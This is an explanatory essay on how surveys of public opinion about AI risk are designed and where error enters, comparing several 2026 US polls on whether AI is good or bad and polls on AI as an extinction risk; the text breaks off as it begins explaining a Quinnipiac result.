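# What surveys of public opinion on AI risk measure, and how policy should use them

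## How people answer survey questions, and where error enters

Surveys of public opinion on AI risk are polls and academic studies in which researchers ask members of the public how they see the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), from lost jobs to human extinction, and what they want governments to do about them. Campaigners, legislators and journalists quote the results, often as a single percentage. The field has grown quickly. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review published by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI, draws on a database of 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, with 1,872 separate questions.

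Surveys of whether Americans see AI as good or bad give quite different results, and each side of a dispute over one AI bill has paid for its own polls. Some of the disagreement among polls comes from how people answer questions, and some from how pollsters find respondents. Decades of survey research, nearly all of it on other subjects, are relevant to both.

### Four steps from question to answer

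In 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might end the human race. Of those who answered, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) summarises a model by the psychologists Tourangeau and Rasinski, which divides answering such a question into four steps. People decide what the issue is, search their minds for relevant thoughts, combine those thoughts into an attitude, and match that attitude to one of the options offered.

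Respondents can understand YouGov's question in different ways. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that ran its own poll in April 2023, pointed out that "concerned" could mean thinking extinction is likely, thinking it would be terrible if it happened, or feeling anxious about it. Someone who thinks extinction would be terrible can truthfully choose "very concerned" even if they put the chance at one in a million. Rethink Priorities therefore asked separately how much people worry about AI in daily life and how probable they think extinction is.

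Respondents then recall what they know about AI, but only part of it comes to mind in the few seconds a survey allows. One remembers a film, another a news report about worried scientists, and a third the chatbot that helped with a job application last week. Earlier questions also affect recall, so a respondent who has just answered several questions about dangerous machines will recall different things from one who has just answered questions about medicine.

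The third step is judgement, and many people will be judging the subject for the first time. The respondent with the helpful chatbot and the alarming news report has to decide how much weight to give each, with little guidance.

Finally, the respondent has to fit their answer to the options, which matter a good deal. Pew Research Center's guide *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment in which Pew asked voters after the 2008 US presidential election which issue had mattered most to them. Of those given a list that included the economy, 58% chose it, compared with 35% of those who had to name an issue in their own words. Only 8% of those given the list went outside it, while 43% of those without it gave an answer that wasn't on it. Questions about AI differ in the same way, since prompted questions name a risk and unprompted ones leave people to name risks themselves. YouGov's question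 was prompted, so although 46% said they were at least somewhat concerned about extinction (the top two categories combined), we can't tell from this how many had ever thought of it before.

### Opinions that people make up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse gave this worry its classic form in the 1960s. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate that followed, sets out his reasoning. Researchers had interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and people's answers to the same policy questions two years apart correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Converse had two reasons for thinking that people had not changed their minds. The national totals had barely moved, so individual changes would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart, whereas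 if opinion had been drifting, they should have agreed less.

Converse proposed that the public contained two groups: people with firm opinions that never changed, and people who picked an answer more or less at random each time. If he was right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 belonged to the random group, and their 1958 answers should not predict their 1960 answers. This prediction held almost perfectly on a question about the government's role in electric power and housing, and came fairly close on the others. Converse concluded that large parts of the electorate had no meaningful beliefs on issues that politicians had fought over for years. A non-attitude, in his sense, is an answer that someone with no prior opinion gives because an interviewer has asked.

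Critics such as Christopher Achen blamed the questions, arguing that vague wording can make people with steady opinions give different answers from one interview to the next. Smith found neither side fully convincing and thought there was no sharp line between attitudes and non-attitudes. He also collected evidence that some people give substantive answers when they don't know. In an experiment on the 1978 General Social Survey, an American academic survey, respondents were asked to place themselves between liberal and conservative. Offering "don't know" as an option raised the share who gave that answer from 4.7% to 22.4%. In an older study of adults in one Illinois community, between 14% and 47% of the people who could not define a term in a question gave an opinion on it anyway.

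Zaller and Feldman offered a different explanation for the same instability. Among Americans who answered identical questions in January and June 1980, they found that only 45% to 55% gave the same answer twice, when about 30% would have done so by chance. In their view, most of these people held many conflicting "considerations", or reasons to favour one side or the other. People answer a survey from a sample of their considerations, which overrepresents those that the questionnaire or the news has just brought to mind. One man in an interview study they cite thought that the rich mostly did not deserve their money but was also angry at welfare cheats, so his support for a guaranteed income depended on which thought was on his mind at the time.

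Both accounts predict unstable answers, but they differ on how informative those answers are. If Converse is right, a large share of any poll on an obscure subject is noise. On Zaller and Feldman's account, the combined answers still reflect which considerations are circulating among the public, though the pollster has influenced which ones come to mind. Polls about AI probably include both kinds of respondent, those with nothing in mind and those thinking of both a helpful chatbot and a frightening headline.

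### Opinions on laws that do not exist

The most direct test for non-attitudes is to ask about something fictitious. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop asked people whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third of respondents offered an opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati notice about a magazine story on his work.

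*Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, Jones's article in *The Spectator*, reports that YouGov later repeated the experiment in Britain. This time 18% gave an opinion, half for repeal and half against. YouGov also told some respondents that politicians of a named party wanted repeal. Among Labour voters who weren't told this, 12% were for repeal and 11% against. Among those told that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, 10% were for it and 24% against. Among those told that some Labour politicians wanted it, 19% were for it and 4% against. Conservative voters showed a similar pattern. The party subgroups were small, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

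People who give opinions on invented issues guess what the question is about and answer that, rather than choosing at random. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) report asking the British public in 2006 about two invented bills. They got opinions from 15% on a "Monetary Control Bill" and 11% on an "Agricultural Trade Bill". Labour supporters were more likely than others to support the trade bill, and Sturgis and Smith suspect they thought it concerned aid and debt relief for poor countries, which were in the news. In the earlier American studies, the share giving an opinion fell from a third to about a tenth when interviewers first asked whether people had one. People who knew more about politics were somewhat less likely to give an opinion on an invented issue, but those who said they were interested in politics were more likely to, so pollsters cannot solve the problem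 by listening only to people who say they follow the subject.

Respondents are in nearly the same position when a pollster asks about a real AI bill that hardly anyone has read. They will infer its contents from its name, the pollster's summary and whoever seems to support it.

### Wording, order, framing and agreement

To measure how much a question's form affects the answers, pollsters use a split-ballot experiment. They randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question. The groups differ only by chance, so any gap in their answers too large to be due to chance must come from the differences between the versions.

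A wording effect is a difference in answers caused by changing the words or answer options in a question about the same matter. In 2005 Pew found that 51% of Americans favoured making it legal for doctors to give terminally ill patients "the means to end ...", but only 44% favoured making it legal for doctors to assist such patients "in committing suicide".

An order effect is a change in people's answers caused by what they answered or heard earlier in the survey. Zaller and Feldman describe a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among respondents who were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most favoured. Presumably, people who had just supported access for their own side found it awkward to refuse the other. Earlier questions can also make answers differ more.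 In December 2008, 78% of Americans told Pew they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, but the figure was 88% when the question came straight after one about President Bush's performance.

Framing effects arise when a question, or a text before it, highlights particular aspects of an issue or arguments about it. In January 2003 Pew asked about military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, and 68% were in favour and 25% against. When the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% were in favour and 48% against. Either answer can be sincere, because the second question specified a possible consequence of the war that the first left out, so neither result should be dismissed as a distortion of the public's real view.

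Net figures also leave out people in the middle. Dreksler and colleagues cite a British government survey in which 28% said AI had more risks than benefits and 14% said the opposite. Pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one, but the largest group, 43%, thought the risks and benefits were equal.

Agreement bias, also called acquiescence, is the tendency to answer "yes", "true" or "agree" whatever the question. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions*, a paper in *Political Analysis*, shows that it can distort the estimated share of people who hold a belief and the correlations calculated from their answers. According to Pew's guide, the tendency is stronger among less educated and less informed respondents, and the remedy is to have people choose between two opposed statements.

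*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a 2023 Pew study that measured an extreme form of the tendency to answer yes regardless of the question. Respondents answered 16 yes/no questions, many of them about rare characteristics, so that almost nobody answering truthfully could say yes to ten. In online samples of people who had signed up to take surveys, 8% did, compared with between 1% and 2% in samples that Pew had drawn at random.

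Respondents who say yes to everything distort estimates of rare beliefs the most. Suppose they make up 8% of a sample and the other 92% answer honestly. A belief that half the public holds will come out at 54%, which is tolerable, but a belief that 5% of the public holds will come out at nearly 13%.

### Who answers

The gap between those two kinds of sample comes from how people are recruited. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Pew, for example, picks addresses at random from a list of American homes and writes to the people who live there. An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often through an online advertisement. The pollster selects a sample from the pool and weights it to resemble the population in age, sex and other characteristics.

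Random selection justifies the margin of error. If a pollster draws 1,000 people at random from a large population in which a share *p* holds some view, the share in the sample varies from one draw to the next with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/1,000). The product *p*(1 − *p*) is largest, at 0.25, when opinion divides evenly, so pollsters use that as the worst case. About 95% of draws give a share within 1.96 standard deviations of *p*, which in the worst case is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3.1 percentage points either way.

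For a subgroup of 250 people, the margin of error doubles to 6.2 points. It is also about 6.2 points for the difference between the two halves of a split-ballot experiment with 500 people each. Net support on an evenly divided question has the same margin in the full sample of 1,000, because each person who switches sides lowers one count and raises the other.

The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from random sampling. It leaves out errors caused by people whom the pollster could not reach or who refused, mistakes in weighting, false answers, and the effects of wording, order and framing. With 100,000 respondents, the margin would shrink to 0.3 points, but the seven-point gap between Pew's two questions on assisted dying would remain. The formula also requires a known chance of selection, and for an opt-in panel nobody knows the chance that a given person would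 join.

Opt-in panels also attract bogus respondents, who click through as fast as they can to collect the reward. Mercer tested for them in November 2024 with 11,114 American opt-in respondents. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% said that in 2023 they had received payments from a government agency that closed in 1920. Eighteen per cent failed at least one of four trap questions like these. Removing them cut the share who said yes to nearly everything from 7% to 1%. A more elaborate check, keeping only people whose name and address matched a voter registration record, raised that share to 12%, because the people who refused to give their details were mostly honest respondents.

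Bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. In a 2022 experiment, Pew Research Center asked opt-in respondents whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of those under 30 said yes, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic. Weighting cannot correct this, and if a sample has too few young people, it may give bogus respondents more influence. The resulting errors can reach the news. After an opt-in poll result about Holocaust denial among young Americans went viral, Pew put the question to its own randomly recruited panel and found that very few young people denied the Holocaust, according to *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, an article on the political science blog Good Authority.

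Some opt-in polls are still worth using. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* of May 2026, Courtney Kennedy, who leads Pew's work on methods, accepts that opt-in and probability polls can give similar results when they ask all adults about a broad matter, such as approval of a president. She adds that some probability polls in recent elections were badly wrong because of poor weighting. Opt-in polls are least reliable for young adults and for rare beliefs and behaviour. An opt-in finding that most people want AI regulated is therefore much more reliable than one that 6% of people under 30 hold some startling view about it.

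Some companies now ask an AI model what the public thinks instead of surveying people, a practice called silicon sampling. Kennedy reports that in many studies, including Pew's own, the simulated answers stereotyped groups, captured Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understated how much people disagree. She accepts that models may get better at imitating people, but objects that the purpose of a poll is to give actual people a voice. Checking a simulated answer to a new question about AI also requires asking real people that question, which is the work the simulation was meant to save.

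Of the 112 studies about AI whose sampling Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, 39% recruited online and used quotas or weights to bring the sample closer to the population, and 43% recruited online and used neither. Their database stops in 2023, and 92% of the public opinion surveys in it came from academic publications, so these figures describe university research better than the commercial polls that newspapers quote.

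The review also found that few researchers had tested whether their questions measured what they were supposed to measure. As of January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no survey that had tracked American attitudes to AI over time. Of the questions in the database, 88% dealt with what people know or believe about AI and only 4% with what they feel. In many surveys, researchers assumed that respondents were familiar with AI without checking, so it is impossible to separate considered answers from non-attitudes.

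## Five surveys of whether Americans see AI as good or bad

Pollsters have no standard question for whether Americans see AI as good or bad. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026 for the website Our World in Data. Roser used only probability samples because he thought opt-in polls were too prone to bias. One pollster phoned randomly generated numbers, and the other four used online panels that recruit their members at random, mostly by post.

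The pollsters asked people to judge different things. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. For *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Gallup asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people to rate "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on the U.S." over the next ten years on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative, with "equal" in the middle.

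The other two pollsters offered no middle option. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewers asked whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked whether AI was good or bad for society, with answers ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Subject | Positive | Middle | Negative | Net |
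|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Growing use in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% | −43 |
| Gallup | 4–11 May | 3,270 | Harm and good that AI does | 9% | 52% | 39% | −30 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 | Impact on the US over ten years | 18% | 35% | 39% | −21 |
| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Effect on day-to-day life | 34% | not offered | 55% | −21 |
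| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Effect on society | 42% | not offered | 57% | −15 |

The last column is the positive share minus the negative share. Respondents not counted in a row were unsure, gave no opinion or skipped the question.

In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive about AI, and even the smallest gap, 15 points, is well outside sampling error. Strong views were also more often negative. As Roser points out, 17% in the Ipsos poll called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 21% expected a very negative impact and 8% a very positive one.

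The gap between negative and positive answers varied enough across the five surveys that a campaigner could accurately quote whichever result suited them. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey, but by less than 1.4 to one in the Ipsos poll. Most respondents were negative about AI in three of the surveys, but only 39% were in the other two.

### What a middle option does

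Between 35% and 52% of respondents chose the middle answer in surveys that offered one. Without that option, people with mixed feelings have to pick a side or decline to answer, and 11% of Quinnipiac University's respondents gave no opinion.

For Gallup's result to match Quinnipiac's, the 52 points in the middle would have to split into 25 for good, 16 for harm and 11 for no opinion. For Pew's to match, 25 of its 37 middle points would have to go to the positive side and only 3 to the negative. If people in the middle do lean that way, a middle option draws far more people from the positive side than from the negative, which makes the public look more pessimistic.

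This is only a guess, because the surveys also differ in subject, month and interview method, any of which could account for part of the gap. A split-ballot experiment with and without the middle option would test that guess.

People also choose the middle answer for different reasons. Some have weighed AI's good and bad effects and found them balanced, some feel strongly both ways, and some have no view and pick the least committal answer. Pew gave online respondents no "not sure" option for this question, so its 37% probably includes some people with no view.

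Pew's 9% is the share of Americans who are more excited than concerned about AI, so it leaves out people who are excited but at least as concerned. Quinnipiac University asked about the two feelings separately and found that 35% were very or somewhat excited and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people were both.

If people held these opinions before the pollster called, they should give similar answers when asked again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center put its question to many of the same people in February or March and again in June or July. Among the 1,089 people it compared, the correlation between the two answers was 0.64. That is higher than the correlations Converse worked from, but his were over two years instead of four months, which makes the AI answers look more stable by comparison. Still, if people had chosen at random, the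 correlation would have been near zero.

### How much depends on the subject

Results can vary much more with the subject of the question than they do among the five surveys. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about AI's likely impact on 13 areas, some in its spring survey and others in its summer one. Medical research and discoveries was the only area where positive answers exceeded negative ones, by 41 points. Most areas drew more negative answers than positive ones, and the gap was 63 points for personal privacy and data security.

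A small change in a question's subject can also look like a change in opinion. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 59% thought AI would do more good than harm for "medical advances", and 24% thought the reverse. A year later the pollster asked about "health care" instead, and 43% expected more good and 45% more harm. The two results can't be compared as a trend, because health care covers much more than medical advances. It includes insurance, for example, and 71% in the 2025 poll were uncomfortable with an AI tool screening health insurance claims.

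### Has opinion become more negative?

Pew has the longest run of results among the five. The first row below comes from a differently worded question.

| Pew Research Center survey | More excited | Equally | More concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| December 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
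| June 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

In 2021, Pew told people that "artificial intelligence computer programs" learn tasks that humans typically do, "for instance recognizing speech or pictures", before asking about the increased use of such programs. Later surveys dropped this introduction and referred only to "artificial intelligence (AI)". Recognising pictures is a fairly tame example of what AI does, so the change in wording could account for some of the difference between 2021 and today. Roser describes the change in a note, and his comparison of a two-to-one ratio in 2021 with more than five to one in 2026 compares answers to the two different wordings.

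However, the change in wording cannot explain the main jump in concern, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, because the wording stayed the same over that period. Concern was 37% with the old introduction and 38% without it, but a wording effect could have cancelled out a real change between 2021 and 2022, so December 2022 is the safest starting point. From then until June 2026, the share who were more concerned rose by 14 points and the share who were more excited fell by six. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 may have contributed, but Pew's question doesn't measure why views changed.

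Pew's totals have hardly changed since 2023, but two of the other pollsters have found that opinion of AI worsened over the past year. In Gallup's polls, the share saying AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. In Quinnipiac's, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% over a similar period. Pew's figure rose by two points, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance.

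Pew's answer options may be part of the reason. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2025 and is now alarmed gives the same answer both times. Pew's total also combines age groups whose views have changed differently. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of them were. In Gallup's surveys, the share of that age group seeing more harm than good rose even more sharply, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

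Question order may also have inflated Quinnipiac's rise. If interviewers asked the questions in numbered order, respondents in 2025 had just described how often they used AI tools and what for, while those in 2026 had just answered questions about their excitement, their concern, the pace of AI development and how far they trusted it. Saying that they were concerned about AI might well have made harm easier to think of a few minutes later. Gallup's result suggests that an order effect is unlikely to account for the whole 11 points. Some of the increase may also have come from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%.

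Gallup found that 40% of Americans saw AI as doing more harm than good in 2023, so the rise of the past year has only undone an earlier fall.

### What people picture when they read "AI"

Five surveys can't support the claim in Roser's title, *No matter how you ask*. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a July 2026 HarrisX poll in which 56% of voters had a favourable view of AI and 36% an unfavourable one. *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (Napolitan News Service, 2025) found voters evenly split in December 2025, when 41% thought "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" were good for America and 40% thought they were bad.

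Both polls covered registered voters rather than all adults, and neither was among Roser's five. These limits aren't enough to dismiss them, especially as Pew's own head of methods accepts that opt-in and probability polls can agree on broad questions. The Napolitan question also made people think of a particular product. A voter who uses ChatGPT to write emails may have judged that use, while another pollster's respondent may have judged robots or job losses.

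In 2025, Ipsos found Americans split 42% to 41% over the statement that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In Pew's survey that year, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Second Raven, in *What Do People Really Think About AI*, tried to explain how two major polls could differ so much.

The two results are compatible. The Ipsos statement was about whether the benefits of AI products and services outweigh their drawbacks, while Pew asked how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Someone can be glad to have a translation app and still be uneasy about where AI is heading.

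Ipsos asked people to agree or disagree with a favourable statement, so agreement bias may have raised the 42% who agreed. The 41% who disagreed should include people who think the benefits and drawbacks are equal, because the statement said there are more benefits. Second Raven counts these people as thinking that the drawbacks are greater, though some of them would have chosen Pew's middle option.

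Second Raven, which uses an AI system to interview survey respondents, put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults in October 2025. The system then asked what they had been thinking of. Most had thought mainly of tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had in mind virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some pictured something futuristic they had never used.

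The more striking difference was between people who had thought only about effects on individuals and the 36% who had considered at least some effects on society, such as lost jobs or weaker privacy. In the first group, 62% thought benefits outweighed drawbacks and 10% disagreed, while in the second, 31% thought so and 39% disagreed. Second Raven concludes that what people had in mind entirely determined their answers.

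A comparison like this can't show that thinking about society makes people more critical of AI, because Second Raven did not assign people at random to think about themselves or about society. It sorted them by what they told the interviewer after giving their answer. People who already disliked AI may have brought up jobs and privacy to justify that answer. Or something else, such as education or a bad experience at work, may have made people both more critical and more inclined to talk about society.

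The group that considered society was also small, with about 180 people, too few to be confident that its 31% to 39% split was negative at all. The gap between the two groups is much too big to be chance, but the claim that they reached opposite conclusions depends on that eight-point difference. Overall, 50% agreed with the statement and 20% disagreed, so the survey did not reproduce the even split it was meant to explain. Second Raven published the work itself, in a post that also recommends AI-assisted interviews of the kind it runs.

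Polls that ask the same people about AI's effects on society and on them personally give better evidence. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), respondents called AI bad for society by 57% to 42%, but were almost evenly divided on whether it was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. Similarly, in a Fox News poll of voters in November 2025, 50% thought AI was a good thing in day-to-day life but only 37% thought it was good for society in general, according to Balara's *How do voters feel about AI* (2025).

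Asking about the individual instead of society therefore raised the Ipsos net figure by 16 points, from −15 to +1. The gap between Second Raven's two groups was 60 points, so much of it probably comes from differences between the people in them. Questions about people's own lives can also get negative answers. Quinnipiac found a 55% to 34% majority for harm in day-to-day life, but it asked what AI would do in the future, and people may be more pessimistic about that than about what AI does now.

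Experiments can test whether the choice of words changes people's answers. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran two on 2,000 Americans in 2018, before most people had used a chatbot. In the first, reported in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, they asked each person whether they agreed that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots", chosen at random, require careful management. Across the three versions, 82% agreed and 6% disagreed, and the choice of term made no detectable difference. But hardly anyone objects to managing a technology carefully, so this statement was unlikely to show a difference between the terms.

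In their second experiment, Zhang and Dafoe showed people ten technologies, all of which used AI or machine learning, and asked which of them used "AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". Each person saw only one of the four terms. For every technology except social robots, the share of people who selected it depended on the term, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. Among people given the term "AI", 63% picked virtual assistants and 56% picked driverless cars, but fewer than half picked Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix recommendations.

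Some of this was carelessness, since even among people given the term "robotics", only 68% selected industrial robots. The Centre for the Governance of AI also suggests that people stop thinking of a technology as AI once it becomes commonplace. If so, people asked about "AI" leave out many of the uses they take for granted, and their answers are weighted towards newer ones.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a more recent test of definitions, although the fieldwork was several years old by the time it was published. Researchers asked 250 people to define AI in their own words. Some described a machine that mimics human intelligence, and others described a human creation, a form of computation, or a sentient, autonomous being. The researchers then showed each person one of five definitions, chosen at random, all of which presented AI as a way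 of finding patterns in large amounts of data.

People understood AI better after reading a definition of it, and two of the five definitions made them less likely to focus on AI as sentient or conscious. Every participant read a definition, so part of the improvement may have come from answering the same nine questions twice. Those questions covered what AI is and can do, such as whether it could develop a consciousness, not whether people thought it good or bad.

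## Polls on whether AI could end humanity

Polls taken since August 2025 have found that anywhere from 16% to 73% of Americans see AI as a danger to humanity's survival, depending on the question. The 16% is the share who picked AI from a list as one of the most likely causes of human extinction, and the 73% is the share who told an interviewer they were concerned that it could threaten human survival. Polls have found other figures for the share who mention AI without being prompted and the share who think extinction is likely.

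### YouGov's two polls of April 2023

On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". It found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all. Another 40% were not very or not at all concerned, and 13% were not sure.

Respondents had first answered questions about how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence and whether they would support a six-month pause on some AI development. The pause question quoted an open letter in which technology leaders warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April to rule out the possibility that these questions had turned people against AI.

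As YouGov explains, the second poll dropped the question about overtaking human intelligence and put the pause question after the ones on extinction. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, then about AI alongside eight other possible causes. The 10% who said AI could not possibly end humanity skipped the question about concern. Again, 46% were at least somewhat concerned.

YouGov changed too many things at once for us to be sure from the matching results that question order made no difference. If the critics were right, moving the pause question should have lowered concern. But opening with several questions about the end of humanity could have raised it, since someone who has just called extinction "somewhat likely" may feel bound to say they are concerned. If the pause question had added six points in the first poll and the new opening had added six in the second, both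 polls would have come out at 46%, and nobody could have detected either effect.

YouGov also didn't assign people at random to the two versions. It surveyed different people in different weeks, sampling from all adults the first time and only citizens the second. Such differences seem to have mattered for the pause question, whose original wording got 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second. The drop could have come from the later date, the different sample or the question's new place in the survey, and any of these could have affected the extinction question too.

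Even with a perfect design, polls of this size would have missed a small order effect. The margin of error is about 0.7 points for the first poll and 3.1 for the second, which makes the margin for the difference between them √(0.7² + 3.1²), or about 3.2 points. A proper test would be a split-ballot experiment on the position of the pause question. YouGov could have run one, since it ran a split-ballot experiment on the wording of that question in the second poll.

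Still, the second poll makes it hard to argue that the pause question produced most of the concern. If it had, concern should have fallen sharply when YouGov moved it, unless the other changes offset nearly all of the drop. A separate poll by the research company Conjointly got similar results with the same question.

Later results have varied more than the two April polls did. Concern was 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, and 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It was back at 45% in a YouGov (2026) survey that ended on 2 April 2026. That survey asked about extinction last, after questions about deepfakes, harmful weapons and whether to trust AI with deadly force. If hearing about AI's dangers reliably raised concern, one would expect more than 45%, although three years of news separate this survey from the 2023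 polls.

The total can also hide a change in only one group, or changes in opposite directions between groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

### More concern about AI than about extinction itself

Early in the second April poll, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race. 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the poll, 46% said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause it. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because anyone worried that AI will end the human race should also be worried that the human race will end.

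The contradiction is much larger for nuclear weapons. Two-thirds were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity (66%), so at least 23% of all respondents had that concern but hadn't said they were concerned about humanity ending.

YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. But the question was about concern, and people can be more concerned about a specific cause of extinction than about extinction in general without making that mistake. Zaller and Feldman's account, in which people answer survey questions based on whatever comes to mind at the time, fits at least as well. "The end of the human race" is abstract and brings little to mind, while "nuclear weapons" reminds people of bombs, wars and films. Respondents had also spent longer thinking about extinction by the time they reached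 the specific causes.

A similar pattern appeared in early 2026, when YouGov found 41% concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, compared with 45% concerned about AI doing so that spring. The samples were separate, and the four-point gap could be chance.

The second April poll also found that 10% of people were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including an alien invasion and a worldwide inability to have children. Some of them may be anxious, but YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and Pew found that 7% or 8% of respondents from such panels say yes to nearly everything. If the whole 10% had answered that way and everyone else had answered sincerely, 36 out of 90 sincere respondents, or 40%, would be concerned about AI, which is lower than 46% but still a lot of people.

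### What people name without a prompt

All these questions named AI. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of extinction risk from AI, instead asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people who write "AI", "robots" or "computers", but not those who write only "technology". The share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in late 2025.

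The latest survey had 300 respondents. If the earlier ones were about the same size, chance could explain the rise from 12% to 15%, but not the rise from 7% to 24%. Participants come from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. The Observatory admits that its method is rough and that some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. It puts little weight on the 24% figure alone and more on the upward trend, which seems right if the mix of participants hasn't changed.

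The Observatory calls people who name AI "aware" of the risk and everyone else "unaware". Readers objected that someone can know the argument about AI and still think three other causes are likelier. The Observatory accepted the point but doubted that this affected the results much, because it thought few people seriously worried about three other causes of extinction.

For *British public perception of existential risks*, a Rethink Priorities study, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults nearly the same question, with space for three answers, and weighted the results to match the population. Only 9% listed AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics. Most people gave all three answers, so some may have left AI out for lack of space.

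When YouGov gave British respondents a list of causes in 2023 and let them choose up to three, 17% picked AI. People choosing from the list gave about two answers on average, which should have lowered the figure for every cause. The figure for climate change did fall, to 38%, but the figure for AI rose, so the prompt probably made a real difference. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it but then find the danger plausible, or that they may think of it but be afraid of looking silly.

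In the United States, the pattern is reversed. YouGov (2025) found that 16% of Americans picked "robots / artificial intelligence" from a list in August 2025, fewer than the 24% who named it unprompted in the Observatory's survey a few months later. The Observatory asked for three answers, while YouGov's respondents again gave about two, and its Prolific respondents may think about AI more than most people do. Whatever the reason, 24% is not a safe estimate of the national share.

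The list shows how much concern about AI remains when people have to choose from it. The table compares that level of concern with the level in the second April 2023 poll.

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Chose it as one of up to three likeliest causes, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
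| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Asteroid or meteor | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

The limit of three choices lowers the count for every cause outside the top few, and the data in the two columns were collected more than two years apart. Even so, fewer people were concerned about asteroids than about AI, yet more people picked asteroids. A quarter of Americans said they were concerned about aliens ending humanity, but almost nobody chose aliens from the list, so people evidently say they are "somewhat concerned" very readily. Far more people chose AI than aliens, but much of the concern about AI seems to come from people who agree that it is a danger when a pollster raises it and rank other dangers higher.

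### Why Quinnipiac found 73%

A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026 found that 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The total of 73% is 28 points higher than YouGov's figure from the spring.

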